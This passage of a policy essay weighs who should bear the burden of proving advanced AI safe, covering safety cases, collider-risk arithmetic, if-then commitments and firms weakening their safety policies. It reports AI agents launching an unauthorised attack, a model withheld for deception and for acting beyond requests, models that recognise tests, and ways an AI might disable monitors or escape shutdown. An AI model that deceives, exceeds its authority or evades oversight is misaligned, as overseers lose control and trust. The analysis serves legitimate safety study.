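- **Evidence:** In realistic trials, expert hackers broke out of the environment 1% of the time. When staff planted fake escape attempts, the monitor missed 1% of them.

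The evidence seems to support the claim if the two barriers fail independently, because the chance that both fail is then 1% times 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But an agent skilled enough to break out may also be skilled enough to disable the monitor, and if it always could, the chance would be 1 in 100. A reviewer would also ask whether the agent is a better hacker than the people who tested the environment, and whether its own escape attempts would resemble the fake ones.

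A safety case forces the company to state what has to be true for the system to be safe, so outsiders can challenge the weakest step. This exposes gaps more clearly than a list of test results would. Before OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, for example, a safety case would have had to include the claim that the agents could not communicate with one another, and someone would have had to look for evidence of that. About 1,200 agents turned out to be able to communicate.

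*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) advised governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Companies have begun to adopt the idea. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's promise to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

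In September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that companies should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any run that trains their most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face.

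*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes some real checks in OpenAI's guidelines. Someone has to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The senior leaders who review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company still judges whether the evidence it requires of itself is persuasive.

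### Why "it can't" stops working

The easiest safety case to make is that a model can't do the harm. For example, a chatbot that can't write working attack software needs no safeguards against escaping through a security flaw it discovers. Even this case is hard to support. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because it may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. They therefore want large safety margins.

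As models improve, the claim that they lack dangerous abilities becomes false. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached "critical" cybersecurity risk, the level above "high". Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause this kind of harm, and said that it needed stronger safeguards.

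The developer can then argue either that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to do harm, as in the example of the isolated agent, or that the model is trustworthy and wouldn't try. Safeguards are easier to test, since people can play the part of a hostile model and try to get past them. But the testers have to be about as capable as the model, and this becomes less likely as the model improves. A developer of superintelligence would therefore have to rely heavily on arguing that its model is trustworthy.

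Wasil and colleagues describe two ways to gather evidence that an AI system is trustworthy. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice trains a system by rating its answers, and an expert then checks whether it learned to do the task or merely to give answers the novice would rate highly. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems with more expertise than their own. In the second test, a developer receives a set of models that behave identically, although some follow instructions only when there are signs that someone is watching. The developer has to pick out the deceptive models by examining how they process information. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the inner workings of models that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

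### What physicists' safety arguments leave out

Even an excellent safety case has a limit that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified in arguments about particle colliders. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. When experts calculate the probability of such a disaster, they really calculate it on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The total risk is

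P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

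A lower estimate would hardly reduce the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chance of a flaw, the total would still be one in a million, because the risk from a flaw doesn't depend on the physicist's estimate.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers do not deserve retraction. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout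 killed a Japanese fisherman.

An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, ran for five years on a flawed safety argument. People worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005 Max Tegmark, the physicist who now leads the Future of Life Institute, and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only ever observe that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. They corrected for this and still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

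A safety case is more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments, because all of them would have to fail for it to be wrong. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider is a good example. Its first argument was that any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. Its second was that, even without evaporation, a black hole would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be a serious danger, which current physics makes unlikely. Its third was that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

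Ord and colleagues nonetheless thought that this analysis should not settle the question. If we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. Their case is most open to dispute here, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a way for a collider to destroy the planet. A physicist could reasonably put the remaining chance far below 0.15%.

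That reply is much weaker for advanced AI, because there is already a plausible mechanism for a loss of control. *Affirmative safety* gives a risk limit of 1 in 100,000. If a safety case has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and a flawed case would leave a 1 in 100 chance of losing control, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, even if the risk calculated in the safety case is zero. A second, fully independent argument of the same quality could reduce this to 1 in a million. But it is hard to find arguments about AI that don't all rest on the same assumption, such as that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere.

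### Can anyone prove a negative?

None of the proposals has to require a company to prove that its system will never cause a catastrophe, which critics rightly say no company can do. Companies could instead give evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, as reactor designers do for core meltdowns. An engineer who runs 3,000 realistic trials without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

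A developer also does not have to rebut every disaster scenario someone can imagine. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. Their reply, which resembles Hansson's test of alternative effects, was that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it.

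The objection is stronger as a practical complaint. To show by testing alone that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Large AI companies can run that many, but they can't easily make each trial resemble a real opportunity for an AI system to escape human control.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

Some critics think that requiring good evidence of safety is in effect a ban, since nobody knows what such evidence would look like for a system much more capable than people. They add that officials might instead settle for something companies can supply, such as thousands of pages of paperwork or proof that a model never uses a racial slur. The rule would then be expensive without making anyone safer.

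Requiring developers to show safety first would not ban most AI systems, because developers could still show that those systems lack dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes safety cases acceptable to people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects AI progress to stall should expect the burden to stay light, because it becomes heavy only if AI becomes as powerful as those worried about it predict. Bengio and colleagues would also exempt small, predictable models from most of the bureaucracy.

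Critics who say that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban are largely right about superintelligence. Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, says in Hardin's account that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yet the statement uses the word "prohibition", and nobody knows whether anyone can meet its conditions. Bengio and colleagues admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the main safety problems in time. The better reply to the critics is to accept their description, because the rule is meant to stop any company that can't give a good reason to believe its system won't kill everyone. People who defend the rule this way also have to accept its drawbacks, including any cures that arrive late.

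The worry about empty paperwork is harder to answer. Falsifiable claims, outside auditors and liability for false statements would help. But an official who approves a disastrous system will get the blame, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a safe one is blocked. Critics have complained for decades that this makes drug regulators too cautious. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, and could also make the opposite mistake and approve whatever is well documented.

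### Careless rivals and large incumbents

If only careful companies take on the burden, careless ones may overtake them, an argument OpenAI itself makes. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to improve their safety and security, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed rules for all leading developers. A commentary with the same title by Downes (2026) quotes the central principle, that progress past each new threshold of ability "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place."

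This is a good argument against relying on volunteers, and it supports a law that binds every developer. A law would also remove the need to guess which companies are careful, since each would have to show that it is. But one country's law can't bind developers elsewhere. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want national regulators to be able to help negotiate international agreements. Without an international agreement, a strict rule could allow a country with weaker rules to take the lead, and a regulator would have to count that as a disadvantage of the rule.

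Shared rules can also be too vague to restrain anyone. OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a company must do to pass it. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh for a proposal meant as a starting point, but until somebody sets the standard of proof, a developer could agree to the principle and change nothing.

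Large companies might also gain from the rule because they can afford to comply. A safety case that cost $20 million would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Bengio and colleagues would limit the most demanding scrutiny to the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, which would exempt most small companies. But a new company trying to join the leaders would have to meet standards that the established ones had probably helped to write. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that incumbents don't always expect to benefit from safety rules. Still, the danger is serious enough that the rule itself should account for it. A regulator that set a limit on the risk of concentrated power, as in *Affirmative safety*, would have to consider whether its own requirements were adding to that risk.

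### What evidence developers could give in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

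OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that missed its standard shows that a developer's tests can produce evidence against its commercial interest, and that the developer will sometimes act on that evidence. It also counters the claim that putting the burden of proof on developers is unworkable. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Outsiders can't tell from this decision how many models another company would have released, or whether OpenAI would still hold a model back if a rival were about to overtake it.

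A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. Deception in a test shows that a model can deceive people and sometimes will, but good behaviour may mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues cited a case in which an Anthropic model seemed to notice that it was being tested. METR found that models have since become better at this. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines require staff to track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

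In the collider formula, test awareness raises the chance that a safety argument is flawed, and it can undermine several arguments at once. Running more tests does not help if the model recognises them all. Test awareness weakens evidence about safeguards less, because engineers can attack an isolated environment themselves without relying on the model to behave naturally. So developers in late 2026 could make a reasonable case for many limited uses of their models, and a partial one for running a highly capable model under strict safeguards. Nobody could show that such a model would remain trustworthy without those safeguards, let alone that the risk of losing control of it was below 1 in 100,000.

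OpenAI wrote in September that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". If a government made that a legal requirement and used the numerical limit from *Affirmative safety*, developers would have to stop short of the most capable systems until the science improved. A government unwilling to impose that delay would have to choose a lower standard of proof and tell the public how much risk it was accepting for them.

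## Acting while the evidence is incomplete

Companies are improving AI faster than anyone can gather evidence about its risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The dilemma leaves out the options between those two extremes. In 2025, several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that these would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would do so, but the companies treated the uncertainty as enough reason to take a manageable precaution. They still released the models, but with extra safeguards.

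### Will there be a later chance to intervene?

Waiting is less dangerous if people can still step in later. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a popular argument that they can:

1. Before superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, and give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
2. Each of these steps is a checkpoint at which people can refuse to go further. If they miss them all, they can still switch the AI off.
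3. So people can prevent the catastrophe when the time comes.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that superintelligent AI would at first depend on people for energy and chips, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so it would have a reason to keep us alive.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after someone builds superintelligence offer little protection. Such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons, and copy itself widely before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. If the term means being far better than people at planning and persuasion, it is no surprise that such a system gets past every barrier. People might still stop a less capable system, as they did when OpenAI's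 agents attacked Hugging Face.

If power grids and banks come to rely on an AI system, switching it off could cause widespread disruption. People would then hesitate to switch it off at a late checkpoint, even if the system did nothing to resist them.

The checkpoint before anyone builds superintelligence is more promising, but it would work only if people recognised that they had reached it and everyone then stopped. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. Models have surprised their developers with new abilities, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted some training and held back a model, which gives slightly more reason to think companies would stop, but it acted alone and its rivals carried on.

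Someone who wants to wait for a later checkpoint is also making a claim about the future. They should be able to say what people will observe there and who will then have the power to stop.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. All three found that when a choice is irreversible and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

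Suppose that releasing a technology earns 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 200.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − (10% × 200) | 0 |
| Wait one period and learn whether it is safe | 90% × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | A release would then be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the developer never releases | 0 |

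By waiting, the developer gives up the 10 it would have earned in the first period but avoids the release in the one case in ten where releasing would be disastrous. The whole gain of 9 comes from what the developer learns, so a pause without any investigation is worth nothing.

Real tests fall between the last two rows. Suppose the tests always pass a safe technology but miss some dangerous ones. If they catch 80% of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 5.2. If they catch only half, waiting is worth nothing, because a technology that passes still has about a 5% chance of causing the loss, and the expected loss is slightly more than the 10 it would earn. In this example, passing the tests doesn't justify a release unless they catch at least about 53% of dangerous technologies. This is one reason it matters so much that AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

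If the possible loss were under 110, releasing the technology immediately would be better than waiting, even if waiting would provide perfect information. And if a rival would release the same technology in the meantime, one developer's delay might not prevent the loss.

The same reasoning can count against a restriction. Suppose a law would prevent 10 units of harm in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of permanently blocking a benefit worth 200 units. Passing it now has an expected value of 0, while waiting one period to learn whether it would block the benefit has an expected value of 9.

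Restrictions are rarely as permanent as extinction because governments can repeal laws, but repeal is often hard in practice. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against a measure that would have removed regulation, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. The Senate dropped the ban from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. They argue that if it had passed, Congress would probably not have reversed it or soon replaced the state rules with federal ones.

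A legislature can reduce the lasting damage from a mistaken restriction by adding a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless legislators renew it. Supporters of a restriction with such a clause should therefore need less evidence to justify it.

### Four ways to act before the evidence is in

Governments have several options that don't require anyone to prove first that AI will cause a catastrophe, but supporters of each option still bear some burden of proof.

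| Policy | What supporters have to show | What can remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-seeking rules | The information is worth the cost of collecting it | Whether the feared harm is real |
| Resilience | The measure would limit the damage from a plausible shock | Which shock will come, and whether AI will cause it |
| If-then commitments | A particular ability would call for a particular safeguard | When a model will have that ability, if ever |
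| State capacity | Governments may need to act on advanced AI | What they will need to do |

### Evidence-seeking rules

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence about AI. For example, governments could set up institutes to study AI. They could also require developers to register their most capable models, let outsiders assess the risks, document how to shut a model down, and report incidents. Governments could take any of these measures without assuming that a particular risk is real.

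Acting on incomplete evidence can require very little of companies. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

Few governments had done much of this by February 2025. In Casper and colleagues' assessment, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, China and South Korea three each, and Canada, Britain and the United States one each. Brazil had only a pending bill. No government had met the goal of letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would put pressure on companies that took fewer precautions than the rest. The American figure is now out of date because California and New York have since passed reporting laws, though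 these also have gaps. Winter and Bullock note that the new whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify.

The main objection to reporting rules is that they can replace action. A company files its reports, officials store them, and both can claim to be dealing with the risk. In the example above, learning whether the technology is safe is worth 9 only because the developer cancels the release if the technology is unsafe. The information would be worth nothing if the developer released the technology regardless.

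Some companies worry instead that reports will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information. This is a good answer to the companies, but it also implies that the reports prevent little until somebody acts on them.

### Resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens describe it as one of four approaches to governing new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution address dangers in advance, while liability and resilience address harm after it occurs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that the first two approaches suit AI poorly, because its risks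 are so hard to identify before people use a system.

People can build resilience without predicting the exact danger, but they have to do some of the work beforehand. A city that can restore its electricity quickly is better off whether a storm, a hostile government or an AI agent caused the blackout.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of "no regret" measures, which they think would help whatever happens with AI:

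- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge and skill, for instance by funding research on AI risks and bringing technical experts into government
- preparing for specific dangers with early-warning systems, incident reports and better defences

Narayanan and Kapoor put a fourth group of measures in a separate category. It includes promoting competition among AI companies, releasing open models, and having several regulators instead of one. They think these measures would help if people remain in control of AI, but admit the measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

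Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so being ready to change course later is little help. This makes waiting before a release valuable. Governments could start with steps they can undo, such as paying for researchers and security teams to use powerful models that stay on the developer's computers.

Even the "no regret" list depends somewhat on how people see AI. It includes encouraging defenders, such as software developers guarding against cyberattacks, to adopt AI, which makes sense if AI is a tool that does what its users want. But someone who fears that AI agents will work against their operators has a reason to keep them away from critical defences, especially after hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same unauthorised attack.

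Resilience has limited value against the worst outcomes, since nobody recovers from extinction or a permanent loss of control. It can help before that point. An escaped AI agent has fewer places to go if other people's computers are secure, and a country with good pandemic defences is harder to attack with an engineered virus. But these measures are not evidence that a developer can control its own model, so they are a weak reason to excuse the developer from providing that evidence.

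### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to an ability that a model may one day have. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, set out the general form of these commitments and thought companies could try them voluntarily before governments made them law. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, and twelve companies had published such commitments by December 2025.

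An if-then commitment doesn't necessarily settle who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company promises stronger security if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the tests are inconclusive. The company can carry on as before if somebody has to prove that the model has this ability, but it must strengthen security if it has to rule the ability out. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 acted as though they had to rule it out, and a well-written commitment would state that requirement.

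In 2026, Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating under OpenAI's framework led the company to require stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra was close to that threshold. The same article reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, so the changes went beyond wording. But when a company revises its rules just as a model reaches their thresholds, outsiders need to know which promises changed.

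### How companies have moved the triggers

Anthropic made the most prominent change. It had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it had to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

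In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that if crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed it. This is a serious weakness of any if-then commitment in which the company judges its own model.

Anthropic also withdrew its promise of an "affirmative case" for safety, which would have put the burden of proof on the company once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher there. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, and only recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" for safety once a model reaches it. In November, METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This suggests that the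 higher threshold may be close, though METR did not use 2018–2024 as its comparison period.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of those reports, according to Anthropic's list of revisions. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. They note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

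Honesty is better than an empty promise, but Anthropic's reasoning also shows that a voluntary commitment is weakest when it becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs it. Williams and Freund conclude that if competition is the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

Other companies have weakened their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced such changes across seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. When companies published accounts of their revisions, readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes from those accounts, and 30% were not mentioned even in general terms.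 Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research to a rate "e.g. 2x" that of 2020–2024. The new version of the threshold referred only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Without the number, it is much harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

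The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments the companies added, which makes the companies look worse than the full record does. If we include those, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Zhu also relied on versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, to classify the changes and check the results, and no second person did so independently. The broad pattern is still believable, since anyone can compare the published texts.

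Existing law only partly addresses this. California requires a company to justify a material change to its published plan, and the European code requires a record of how and why the plan changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both rules with a general explanation, and proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. This would take little effort and make it harder to move a trigger unnoticed.

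Governments could also set the triggers themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticizes companies for choosing theirs ad hoc and with little justification, and proposes a procedure that would let outsiders compare and audit them. But a trigger written into law can quickly go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency update such definitions. The agency would need to be independent of the companies, or they could press it to change the triggers in their favor.

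### Preparing governments to act later

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" means avoiding heavy regulation for now while preparing governments to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be. They also think governments will eventually have to oversee AI and will need years to learn how, so a government that starts hiring experts only when the danger is obvious may be too late.

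Besides reporting rules and whistleblower protection, they want governments to test models, help companies protect them from theft, and hire many more specialists than current laws require. Private companies can pay some of these people many times a government salary, so they suggest a reserve of outside experts officials could call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart, and they think even that is far too little.

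This kind of preparation makes waiting worthwhile, because a government without experts or access to models would learn little from a delay. The case for unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock say that a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost of a measure a thousand times over. That depends on the size of the impact, since a 5% chance of a very small improvement might do less good than spending the same money on vaccines. Most of their proposals are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

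Winter and Bullock's strategy also lets companies continue developing more capable AI by default while governments prepare, so anyone who wants a strict limit now still has to justify it. They defend this partly by observing that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Someone who thinks the last chance to prevent a loss of control could come within a year or two has little reason to find that reassuring.

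Other critics fear that officials with new powers will use them too readily or against political opponents. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list, even though they accept that a loss of control would require quick executive action. As a result, a government could have excellent information and staff but no legal power to stop a model in time, and a legislature that passes 27 laws a year might not grant it quickly. A narrow if-then law could fill this gap. It would let officials suspend a model, pending a quick court hearing, only after specified evidence appeared.

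Winter and Bullock contrast their approach with *anticipatory governance*, which they describe as predicting how a technology will develop and regulating it in advance. They object that governments predict badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

David Guston, the political scientist most associated with anticipatory governance, describes it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. It involves imagining several plausible futures without having to predict which one will happen, bringing the public into the discussion, and having social scientists work alongside engineers.

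Nordmann, a critic of speculative ethics, doubts that we can judge a future world as its inhabitants would, because a new technology changes the people who live with it. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about whether people will be happy living with superintelligent AI. It is a much weaker objection to training officials to test whether a model accepts correction, because they can run that test without knowing what people will value in 2100.
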